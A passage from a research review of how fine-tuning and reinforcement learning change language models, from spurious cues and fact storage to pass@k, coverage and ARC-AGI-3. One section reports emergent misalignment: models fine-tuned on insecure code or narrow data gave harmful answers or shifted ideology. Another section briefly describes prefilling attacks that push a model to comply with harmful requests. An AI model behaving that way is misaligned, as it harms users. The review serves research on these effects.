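| All layers | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
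| Last layer only | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Last layer first, then all layers | 70.6% | 88.1% | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| Lubana and colleagues' method | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model usually based its answer on the box when one appeared in the wrong place, even if the picture contradicted it, and accuracy fell to 23.6%. A test on images without boxes would have missed this flaw because the model classified those images reasonably well.

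The clean images provided little training signal to change the classifier. It had already learned to recognise many objects without a box, since 40% of its original training images had none, and training on clean images could not test what it did when a box was present. In a linear model, this would follow from the projection result, because weights that respond only to boxes get no updates from images without them.

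Lubana and colleagues also studied mixtures of the old and new weights, in proportions from all old to all new. The two networks are linearly connected if every mixture does well on the original data. The researchers conjecture that networks without such a connection must rely on different features, and they found support for this in several datasets and architectures. Networks fine-tuned with low and medium learning rates usually remained connected to the original and still relied on the boxes.

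With a high learning rate, the connection broke and the network stopped relying on the boxes, but such large steps can also destroy useful features, leaving little benefit from pretraining. Fine-tuning also changed the features when every original training image had contained a box. Those classifiers had learned nothing about the photographs themselves, so they had to learn new features to fit the clean images.

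The method in the bottom row deliberately breaks the connection. It penalises the network if mixtures of its old and new weights still do well on images with boxes, and it pulls together the average representations of images with and without boxes in each class. It worked less well on the 100-class version of the dataset. It also used the original images with boxes, which the other methods in the table did not, so its advantage may come partly from better data.

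### When retraining the last layer is enough

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about the same kind of flaw. They used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the standard version, 95% of the training birds are on the matching background. A model trained on it classified 73.8% of images correctly in the worst of the four combinations of bird type and background. When all the training birds were on matching backgrounds, this accuracy fell to 38.4%.

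Then they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. Both classifiers got about 94% right in their worst group, nearly as good as a classifier trained only on birds against grey. The classifiers had learned to recognise the birds, but their last layer gave too much weight to the background. Retraining only that layer, on a small set of images in which all four combinations of bird and background were equally common, matched or beat the best existing methods on standard tests of this problem.

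The same approach failed to remove the reliance on boxes in Lubana and colleagues' experiment. A likely reason is the data used for retraining. Suppose the last layer computes

score = a × bird + b × background,

where each feature is +1 for water and −1 for land, and the correct score is the value of the bird feature. If bird and background always match in the original training data, the weights a = b = 0.5 fit perfectly, but every mismatched bird gets a score of 0. Now retrain the layer on images in which all four combinations are equally common. The mean squared error is

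(a − 1)² + b²,

so training pushes b to 0. If the retraining images have no background, the error is just (a − 1)², and b stays at 0.5. The layer now gives the right score to birds on grey, but an unusual background still cuts the score in half. Kirichenko and colleagues' retraining data contained misleading backgrounds, whereas Lubana and colleagues' contained no boxes.

In a real network, the same units may respond to both the cue and the object, and then no last-layer weights can fully separate them. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the limits of their method on images made of two halves. The top half was a handwritten 0 or 1, which served as the misleading cue, and the bottom half was an object that was harder to classify. Even when the cue was perfectly reliable in training and the original classifier got every mismatched image wrong, a new last layer could usually classify the bottom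 half from the learned features. It could not do so reliably when the bottom half was a photograph of a car or truck, which is much harder to learn than a digit. But if even 1% of the training images broke the pattern, the network learned useful features for these photographs too.

### Facts that fine-tuning cannot retrieve

A network can also store the right information in a form that fine-tuning cannot use. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained transformers on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six facts, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half the people and tested them on the other half.

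When pretraining included only one biography of each person, with the facts always in the same order, the models could recite the biographies but could answer hardly any questions about the second half of the people, with accuracy as low as 0%. Larger models, longer pretraining and different fine-tuning settings did not solve the problem. Accuracy improved greatly when pretraining included several differently worded biographies of each person, or biographies with the sentences in varying orders.

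Allen-Zhu and Li traced this to where the models stored the facts. When a model had trained on varied versions of each biography, a nearly linear formula could recover a person's details from the activations at their name. When it had trained on only one version, the details were spread over the other words of the biography. The model might, for instance, recall an employer only after reading the birth date, birthplace, university and degree that came before it, so it would be unable to answer a question that contained only the name.

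The timing of the questions also mattered. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half of the people into pretraining, the models answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half correctly, even with only one biography per person. The same questions helped little when introduced after pretraining. Yang and Park's models with two separate maps had a similar problem, because they received the missing relations after the maps had formed.

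Training on varied biographies of some people also improved the models' answers about people who had only one biography. This suggests that the models learned a general way of storing facts about people, not just the facts in each text.

These experiments suggest that a repair requires two things. First, the network must already encode the right information in a form usable for the new task, or the training must be strong enough to create it. Otherwise, the model may fit the new examples by some other means, as most of Yang and Park's models did. Second, the fine-tuning data must include cases in which the flawed computation gives the wrong answer. Without them, performance can improve on the new examples while the old computation survives, which masks the flaw.

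### When narrow training changes a model broadly

A small change inside a network can have large effects on its behaviour. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes two experiments by Betley and colleagues. In one, they fine-tuned language models on outdated bird names, and the models began to behave in other ways as if they were in the 19th century. In the other, they fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models gave harmful responses to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call the first effect weird generalization and the second emergent misalignment.

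Both can be seen as a choice between functions that fit the same data. A model that uses old bird names might have learned a rule about birds or a rule about writing as people did in the past. The fine-tuning examples contain no modern topics, so they fit both rules. The broader rule may also be easier to learn. Yang and Park cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, which found that much generalisation of this kind amounts to adding to a model's activations one fixed vector that points towards a concept the model already has.

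Fine-tuning can cause unwanted changes even when the training data is neither harmful nor false. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), fine-tuning models on factually defensible statements about a narrow topic shifted their ideology on many topics absent from the data, sometimes to extreme positions. The statements had passed automated moderation, so checking each example separately would not have prevented the shift.

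Earlier training can also contribute to such effects. *Behavioral Couplings* reports that training a model on documents can link two behaviours without any visible change at the time, so that later fine-tuning on one also brings out the other.

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how strongly models learned a behaviour in one domain, such as giving unsafe advice, with how strongly it appeared in another. For each pair of domains, the two increased together along roughly the same straight line across model families and sizes, when plotted on a probit scale, which stretches out percentages near 0 and 100. Changing the usual training settings or adding common penalties moved a model along the line but not off it, so the behaviour spread less only if the model also learned less of the intended behaviour. Updating only the last three layers could let a model learn the behaviour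 in one domain without the unsafe transfer to others.

The system prompt used during fine-tuning, meaning the standing instructions that precede a conversation, can also affect how widely a model applies what it learns. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) fine-tuned models on the same examples under different system prompts, some giving the model a character close to its default and others a very different one. Across four behaviours and two models, what a model learned in a character far from its default generalised less to other prompts. Training that also preserved the model's default behaviour reduced this generalisation further. The strength of the relationship varied between datasets, and the experiments tested only fixed system prompts.

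Fine-tuning is therefore most likely to make a model worse when the examples also fit a broader, unwanted change that the model can easily make.

### Effects that come and go during pretraining

Whether a model generalises from fine-tuning can also depend on exactly when its pretraining stopped. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints (copies of a model saved during pretraining) from two families of language models, OLMo3 and Apertus. In one test, the prompt contained arithmetic questions whose answers happened to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a question whose answer broke the pattern. The largest OLMo3 model, with 32 billion weights, answered 81% of these final questions correctly after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining. After 2.19 trillion tokens it scored 0%, continuing the pattern instead of doing the arithmetic, and after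 2.21 trillion it scored 81.7%.

Wen and colleagues found that the same fine-tuning can affect checkpoints differently. They fine-tuned checkpoints on inputs and outputs of an unnamed Python function, then asked what the function did. Some checkpoints could describe the function from the examples, while others nearby could not. When they repeated the insecure-code experiment, the same training made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer, so the result of an emergent misalignment test on one checkpoint may not hold for the next.

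These swings are unlikely to be ordinary noise, because the same checkpoints had stable scores on ten common benchmarks and a single further training step hardly changed their answers. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow computations compete for limited space in the network, and that recent training data determine which one prevails. They did not observe this competition directly.

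The choice of checkpoint affected the results of later training on practical tasks. Wen and colleagues compared a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion training tokens, which did well on their prompting tests, with one at 4.9 trillion, which did poorly. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the earlier one scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After more general fine-tuning, they scored 53% and 21% on resistance to prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the start of the model's answer to make it comply with a harmful request. Because the researchers picked these two for their contrasting results, typical checkpoints probably differ less.

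Yang and Park found that their small models were more stable. They fine-tuned 266 of them from earlier checkpoints with the same pretraining loss, and the results had a correlation of 0.84 with those from the final checkpoints. The difference may be because their models learned from only one kind of artificial data, whereas OLMo3 learned from a wide variety of text. In a preliminary experiment, Wen and colleagues continued pretraining an OLMo3 checkpoint on data chosen to favour either arithmetic or copying the pattern, and its answers settled on whichever the data favoured.

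## Whether reinforcement learning reaches beyond the base model

Fine-tuning on given examples can raise the probability of any text, including an answer the model would never have written. In RL, the model has to produce the answer first. In the simplest version, the training algorithm responds to each sampled answer with

change in weights = learning rate × reward × gradient of log(probability of that answer),

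which makes a rewarded answer more probable. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, wrong answers change nothing. Common variants compare each reward with the average for the same question, which lets wrong answers become less likely. But if every sampled answer is wrong, all the rewards equal the average, and again nothing changes.

RL also has the advantage of needing only a way to check answers, not worked solutions, so a model might find methods that nobody has shown it, as game-playing programs trained by RL have done in Go. RL may also do less damage to a model's other abilities, because the model trains on text it already tends to write. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning a small language model on worked mathematical solutions lowered its average score on six unrelated benchmarks by 4 to 8 percentage points. RL on the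 same kind of problem left those scores almost unchanged.

### Success in k attempts

The usual way to estimate what a model could learn from RL is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model answers a question correctly 2% of the time, 128 samples have about a 92% chance of including a correct answer, so RL will soon have one to reward. If the success rate is one in a million, that chance falls to about 0.01%. A training run that sampled 8 answers to each of 1,000 such questions would have less than a 1% chance of producing even one reward.

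Pass@1 and pass@128 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@128 is 92%. After RL, it solves seven of them 90% of the time and never solves the other three. Its pass@1 has risen to 63%, but its pass@128 has fallen to 70%.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, ranging from 7 to 32 billion weights, to versions trained by RL on mathematics. The RL-trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points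 at 128 attempts. Tests on programming and on questions about images gave similar results.

Yue and colleagues also report that the reasoning in the RL-trained models' answers was already fairly probable under the base models. They conclude that the RL methods of the time made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Distillation, which trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, extended that range.

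A base model might reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, especially if it gets many attempts. Answers in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 128 random guesses would include the right one 12% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. In GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. For the AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one unclear case. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the result, although these samples are small.

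Pass@k is harder to interpret as evidence about a model's support, the set of answers it can generate. Language models normally give every token a probability above zero, so strictly speaking every answer is in the support. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution, given astronomically many attempts. But the sampling rules used in practice can exclude answers. In their tests, the models chose only among the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the probability, which made some answers impossible.

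Success within 128 or 1,024 attempts is informative because training can include that many. Failure is less informative, because a model that solves a problem 4.6% of the time still has a 5% chance of failing 64 times in a row. A fall in average pass@k also doesn't show that RL added nothing, because the model may solve some new problems while no longer solving a larger number of old ones.

Bansal and colleagues got a different result when they pretrained a model with a billion weights and applied RL to checkpoints saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% and also raised pass@32. When they first fine-tuned the model on one given solution per problem, RL raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. They conclude that RL narrows a model's range only after such fine-tuning.

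That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to base models in their mathematics tests. The number of attempts may matter more, since Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32, while some of Yue and colleagues' base models needed hundreds to catch up with the RL-trained versions. Bansal and colleagues' models also started out much weaker, which left more room for improvement. Some of their runs on the earliest copies failed to improve, and the figures above exclude those runs.

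Experiments with random rewards give clearer evidence that RL can raise scores without teaching anything new. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100 mathematics questions and rewarded its answers at random. Its scores on other mathematics questions rose, as an earlier study had found. A random reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is right, so the improvement must have come from the model's existing tendencies. The answers it already gives most often receive the most rewards by chance. When Clay and colleagues trained a version of OLMo 3 the same way, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32%.

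### New combinations of known steps

Other researchers report that RL can give models new abilities. According to a later review of the dispute, *ProRL* (2025) found large gains on artificial reasoning tasks that base models did poorly on. Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught models two functions, f and g, separately and withheld the combination f(g(x)). With RL, the models learned to combine them, and the skill transferred to new settings.

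Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested whether the two sides were studying problems of different difficulty. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who worked on molecules.) They pretrained a transformer with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. They then trained copies of it with RL, each on problems from one range of difficulty. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

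On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, regardless of which problems it trained on. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 both in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard did not reliably produce such gains. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Yue and colleagues saw no gain at large k because pretraining had already covered their benchmarks well.

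Training on moderately long problems can help a model solve longer ones. Suppose a model gets each step right 60% of the time, independently of the others. It solves a 12-step problem about once in 460 attempts and a 20-step problem about once in 27,000. During RL on 12-step problems, the model would find some correct solutions, and rewarding them might raise its accuracy on each step to 90%. It would then solve 20-step problems about once in 8 attempts, although it had never trained on one. Its pass@128 on them would rise from 0.5% to almost 100%, even though it had learned no new kinds of steps.

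Real steps are not independent, and a model must also choose which step to take next. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) separated the ability to carry out steps from the ability to combine them. The task used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Starting from 47215, F gives 72154 and then G gives 02154. Each test problem required two to four operations, including at least one F and one G.

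Qu fine-tuned three small language models on different mixtures of single operations and combinations, then applied the same RL procedure to each, rewarding only fully correct solutions. The table shows pass@1 on 150 new combination problems before and after RL. The post-RL figures are averages over three seeds.

| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0% |
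| F, then 100 combinations | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% to 17.2% | 0.1% to 23.4% | 0.5% to 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% to 0% | 0% to 47.6% | 0% to 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4% to 45.2% | 54.8% to 97.9% | 4.6% to 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1% to 98.8% | 96.0% to 98.9% | 19.2% to 86.8% |

After separate training on F and G, all three models carried out each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the test problems in 64 attempts per problem. RL then helped only Gemma. Qu found that, before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. That could be as few as 6 successes in 128,000 samples, but it was apparently enough for RL to build on. Gemma had shown no sign of this ability in a test on 150 other problems.

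By contrast, the models trained on F and then on 300 combinations could sometimes use G correctly within a combination before RL, but they almost always failed to apply it alone. They had learned G in a form tied to one kind of question, as Elhelo and colleagues' models had learned facts. RL still improved their results on combinations. In this experiment, having a few complete solutions to reward mattered more than mastering each operation separately, and Qu acknowledges that testing each operation separately may not improve predictions of what RL can do.

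*Select and Improve* (2026) also found that a model needed some practice at combining steps before RL could help. RL on chains of three to five algebra problems produced large gains if the model had first seen examples with two problems. Without those examples, RL produced no improvement, even though the model could solve each problem on its own. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. One possible explanation is that their models sometimes combined f and g correctly by chance before RL began, as Gemma did with F and G.

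Results on more varied mathematics are also mixed. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by RL on two separate skills often scored above 69% on each but usually failed at problems that required both. Training on combined tasks seems better when possible. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that RL on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while RL on individual skills did not reliably teach models to combine them.

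### Steps the base model lacks

If a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a necessary step, its chance of producing a complete solution is no higher, however well it performs the other steps. Across the experiments, RL that rewards only final answers does not overcome this limit.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by varying the setting of the word problems. The same arithmetic could appear in a story about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They pretrained models on problems of every length in one setting, but only on the simplest problems, those with two operations, in the other. They varied how many of these simple problems they included. They then trained the models with RL on both settings equally, using problems of up to 20 operations.

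When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL did not transfer the model's skills to it. When it made up 1%, the model could solve even 20-operation problems in that setting after RL, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 percentage points. The pretraining data contained no long problems in the second setting, so the model had to combine what it knew about that setting with methods it had learned in the first. Even 1% is a fair amount of practice, though, about 100 million tokens if the percentage refers to tokens.

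Qu's models that had trained only on F fit the same pattern, since they could not perform G and RL never helped them. In *OMEGA*, accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new method because the familiar one no longer worked. It can be hard to tell which kind of failure a model has, because it may be able to perform a step but fail a badly designed test of it.

A developer can supply a missing step by further pretraining or fine-tuning on examples. Bansal and colleagues found that RL was less effective on MATH, a set of competition problems, than on GSM8K. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining made the gains from RL much larger. Making the model four times bigger raised its scores before RL but hardly changed how much RL added.

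### The theory of coverage

Pretraining loss does not reveal whether a model has enough coverage for RL. Suppose two models answer questions that each have one right answer. The first gives every right answer a probability of 50%. The second is certain of the right answer to 93% of the questions but gives it a probability of only 1 in 20,000 on the rest. The usual loss is the average of −log(probability of the right answer), which is about 0.69 for both models:

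first model: −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69

second model: 0.07 × log 20,000 ≈ 0.69

Given 100 attempts at each question, the first model will almost certainly solve them all, while the second will still solve only about 93%. RL should be able to get the first model to answer correctly nearly every time, but it would struggle to improve the second.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a measure that captures this difference. For a chosen number N, it is the probability that a good answer, drawn from a reference distribution π, is at least N times less probable under the model:

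coverage profile at N = probability that π(answer) / model(answer) ≥ N.

Lower values are better. With N = 100 and a reference that always gives the right answer, the profile is 0 for the first model above and 7% for the second. Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the best one, to succeed. For RL, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

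They also prove that ordinary next-token training tends to produce good coverage, and can do so faster than it lowers the loss. This assumes that the pretraining data contain good answers to the task with reasonable probability. In one of their experiments, the difference between the model and the data kept shrinking on average while coverage got worse.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves a limit for RL itself in a simplified model, where only the last layer of a network with fixed features is trained. Each question has exactly one correct response, L tokens long, with V possible tokens at each position. The reward is 1 for that response and 0 for any other. The paper also assumes that some setting of the last layer scores every correct token at least a margin γ above its alternatives.

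If the base model gives the correct response a probability of at least α, the number of answers that RL must check to reduce the error on such questions to ε is roughly

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ².

The first term is 50 when α is 2% and a million when α is one in a million. For a model that can only guess, α is 1/V^L, so the number of checks grows exponentially with the length of the response. A 20-token response with 10 options per token has 10^20 possibilities.

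The base-model barrier follows from this. In the worst case, reducing the average error well below the base model's takes an exponential number of checks. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that no other algorithm using the same base model and rewards can avoid this. Better pretraining methods don't remove the barrier either, because in the worst case, a dataset large enough to give the hardest questions useful coverage would also be large enough to learn the task directly.

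The test used artificial sequences of 128 tokens, with 32 options for each token. The base model's probability of success was below one in a trillion on 4 of the 32 groups of questions. Reinforcement learning with rewards for complete answers improved many of the other groups but left the success rate on these 4 at zero.

The barrier is a worst-case result with restrictive assumptions. A real mathematics problem has many acceptable solutions, so the model doesn't have to find one exact string of tokens. RL on a transformer also usually changes its features, so practice on easier questions could make correct answers to harder ones more probable in ways the theorem doesn't cover. The gains that Zhang and colleagues found on longer problems therefore don't contradict the theorem.

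### Rewards for intermediate steps

The number of checks grows exponentially with the length of the response when the response is checked only at the end. If each correct token is rewarded as the model writes it, the model can try the options at one position, keep the right one and move on. In the worst case, the number of checks falls from about V^L to about V × L, both divided by γ². In the 20-token example, V^L is 10^20 and V × L is 200. In the artificial task, these rewards also raised the average success rate on the 4 groups that had stayed at zero.

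This works partly because the reward supplies information that the base model lacks. A checker that confirms each correct token can reveal the whole answer, much like a worked example.

Clay and colleagues tried a less detailed version on one AIME problem, which asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy

12x² − xy − 6y² = 0.

The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. Both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. One version of the training rewarded only the correct final answer. In the other, a second language model also gave partial credit for any of five valid steps.

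The experiment used three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: one fine-tuned beforehand on a correct derivation, the unmodified model, and one trained to avoid the correct solution. The table shows how often each gave the right answer in 128 attempts.

| | Given the derivation | Unmodified | Trained to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| RL with reward for the answer | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
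| RL with partial credit | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

Clay and colleagues conclude that sufficiently detailed and accurate rewards can teach behaviour that the base model rarely shows, but the table supports a weaker claim. The unmodified model's success rate of 3.9% gives a pass@128 above 99%, so 128 samples would almost always include a correct solution. The model that had no successes before training never learned to reach the right answer, although partial credit taught it to complete more of the steps. The experiment also trained and tested the models on the same problem, so it can't show whether they learned a method that works on other problems.

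Low initial probability doesn't fully explain why the unmodified model stalled at 10% without partial credit. In a simpler test, Clay and colleagues rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B started at 3.5%, about where the unmodified model started on the AIME problem, and reached 99.9%. Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.5% and reached only 10% without partial credit, but nearly 50% with partial credit for text that resembled the quotation. Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation in 10,000 attempts before or after RL with all-or-nothing rewards.

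Rewarding steps can also help repair badly learned patterns. Suppose RL trains the addition network from earlier on 57 + 68. If the network never answers 125, it learns nothing. If it sometimes does, it gets the same reward for the answer whether it carried properly or used a special rule for sums with two carries. Like an ordinary fine-tuning example, the reward therefore doesn't determine which rule the network learns. If the network writes out its work, rewarding each correct step favours proper carrying.

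Zhang and colleagues tested such a reward on their word problems:

reward = 0.2 × (1 if the final answer is right) + 0.8 × (share of steps that are right).

Rewards that took the steps into account raised pass@1 by 4 to 5 percentage points over rewards for the final answer alone on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were longer than any in training. They also reduced structural errors in the solutions. The researchers could check every step automatically because they had generated the problems from known sequences of operations.

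## What deployed systems do on new problems

People who use commercial language models can see how the models handle unusual requests, but they cannot check what was in the training data. Jeremy Howard, who helped develop an early method for pretraining and fine-tuning language models, argued from this kind of experience that the models are good at combining things from their training data but cannot extrapolate outside the training distribution (interview with Tim Scarfe, *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*, 2026). He added that the data are so vast, and allow so many combinations, that nobody yet knows how much models can do by recombining them.

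Howard, who works in research and development, said that several times a day he sees a model go from very clever to ignorant of the most basic facts. He takes this as a sign that the conversation has left the training distribution.

Howard's main example is a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a computer can run. Anthropic had its model Claude write a C compiler in another language, Rust, without giving it any compiler's source code to consult. Howard argues that Claude still did not create the compiler independently, because its training data contained many copies of Clang, a widely used C compiler. Howard, who discussed the result with Clang's creator, Chris Lattner, says Claude's compiler repeated a design choice that Lattner now considers a mistake and that no other compiler shares.

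A shared mistake is good evidence of copying, as when two students hand in the same wrong answer. Scarfe objected that Claude also had a large set of tests, so it could keep correcting its compiler until they passed. Howard replied that existing software passes those tests, so the model had already learned how to pass them. Both explanations could be partly right. Either way, C compilers are too familiar for this example to show what a model would do with a new kind of program.

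Beyond their training data, neural networks tend to continue in straight lines or drift towards a constant. These predictions are usually wrong, but they are more orderly than those of polynomials. Howard compares language models to curves fitted to points, which shoot off in wild directions beyond the data, but this describes polynomials better than neural networks.

### Where the training distribution ends

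Howard's claim is hard to test because it is unclear where the training distribution ends. He counts a C compiler written in Rust as inside the distribution because its components were in the training data, although the data may not have included such a compiler. If every combination of familiar components counts as inside, it is difficult to name a task that would be outside.

Stricter definitions of extrapolation do not help much. Researchers can list what lies outside the support of data they generate themselves, but nobody can do this for human writing. Defining extrapolation as handling inputs outside the convex hull of the training data would include almost every high-dimensional input.

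People can also explain any result after the fact by deciding that a question was outside the training distribution if the answer was bad and inside it if the answer was good. The claim that models fail outside their training distribution is testable only if someone decides beforehand which problems are outside.

Missing context could also explain many failures. A model usually starts a conversation without information about the user's project, the approaches that have already failed or the standard the answer must meet. If that is the only problem, supplying the information should fix the answer without any change to the weights. Some users report that models become much better at research problems after a long and detailed briefing. But a briefing can also break an unfamiliar task into familiar steps, so an improvement does not fully rule out Howard's explanation.

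People also make progress by combining ideas. Suppose an invention requires five ideas and three are already known. An inventor must think of the other two and see how all five fit together. Once other people have published those two, the inventor only has to see how the five fit together. This may be why several groups often solve an old problem at about the same time.

Recombination can therefore be real research, and Howard himself calls it a form of creativity. The remaining disagreement is whether a model can supply a missing idea. Comparing models with people on this point is complicated because people may spend months on a hard problem and learn as they go, whereas a deployed model's weights normally stay fixed while it works.

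### Altering a familiar task

An entirely new theory or invention is an extreme test of extrapolation. A smaller, more controlled test changes one feature of a familiar task. For example, if abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to? With the usual alphabet, the answer is ijl. If the question instead begins with an alphabet in which l and t have swapped places, the letter after k is t, so the answer is ijt. The question contains everything needed to solve it, but the usual alphabetical order, which appears very often in training text, gives the wrong answer.

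Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested language models on puzzles of this kind and found that changing the alphabet exposed weaknesses. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. Their result suggests that a model relies partly on the familiar order and not only on the rule "take the next letter". The model might also have trouble looking up positions in an unfamiliar list, which is a different problem from failing to understand the analogy.

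In Vafa and colleagues' study, three models from 2025 did poorly on a test of gravitational forces. The test was similar in that it presented a very familiar law in an unfamiliar form.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The games require only basic concepts, and people can solve all of them. When the nonprofit ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%.

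In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported much higher scores for OpenAI's new flagship model. The scores depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With the standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations.

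| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%, a very large improvement. Many reports instead compared GPT-5.6 Sol's score with Astra's 99.9%. That comparison is unfair because, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the earlier model's score came from the standard harness.

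Most of Astra's failures with the standard harness must have come from losing information between moves, because the two columns differ even though Astra had the same weights and played the same kind of games with both harnesses. This matters for Howard's argument because someone who saw only the standard results might have concluded that the games Astra failed were outside its training distribution.

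Astra also learned the games quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions taken by those who completed each level. At its maximum reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. A brute-force search would have needed many more actions than Astra.

Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. In one game with adjustable coloured mechanisms, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. Notes do not always show how a model reached its decisions, but with the standard harness they were all that carried over, so any later move that depended on earlier discoveries had to rely on them.

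It is less clear how new the games were to Astra. The scores come from games that ARC Prize withholds from the public, but other games are public, and ARC Prize does not report whether OpenAI trained Astra on those or on similar ones. Such practice could have taught Astra a general strategy for exploring a game, guessing its rules and planning moves, which it could then have applied to the withheld games.

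The results contradict a simple version of Howard's claim, in which a model becomes useless once the rules are unfamiliar, but they do not show that Astra would do as well outside games. Each ARC-AGI-3 game has fixed rules and a definite goal, and an action always has the same effect in the same situation. ARC Prize cites these features as reasons why success on the benchmark does not show that Astra is an artificial general intelligence.

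### Open problems chosen in advance

Unsolved mathematical problems are a useful test because a model cannot recite a solution that nobody has found, but someone has to check that the problems are really unsolved. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. But the model had found these solutions in existing papers, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, had listed the problems as open because he did not know of those papers.

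AI systems have since solved problems that really were open. Most of this evidence is hard to interpret, as the mathematician Terence Tao argued in a 2026 lecture. Companies announce their successes but not their failures. They often do not disclose how many attempts they made or what these cost, and it is unclear how much people guided the model or how much of the solution was already in the literature. For instance, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, called its ten results "a selection". Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had given the cost of each success but not how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success.

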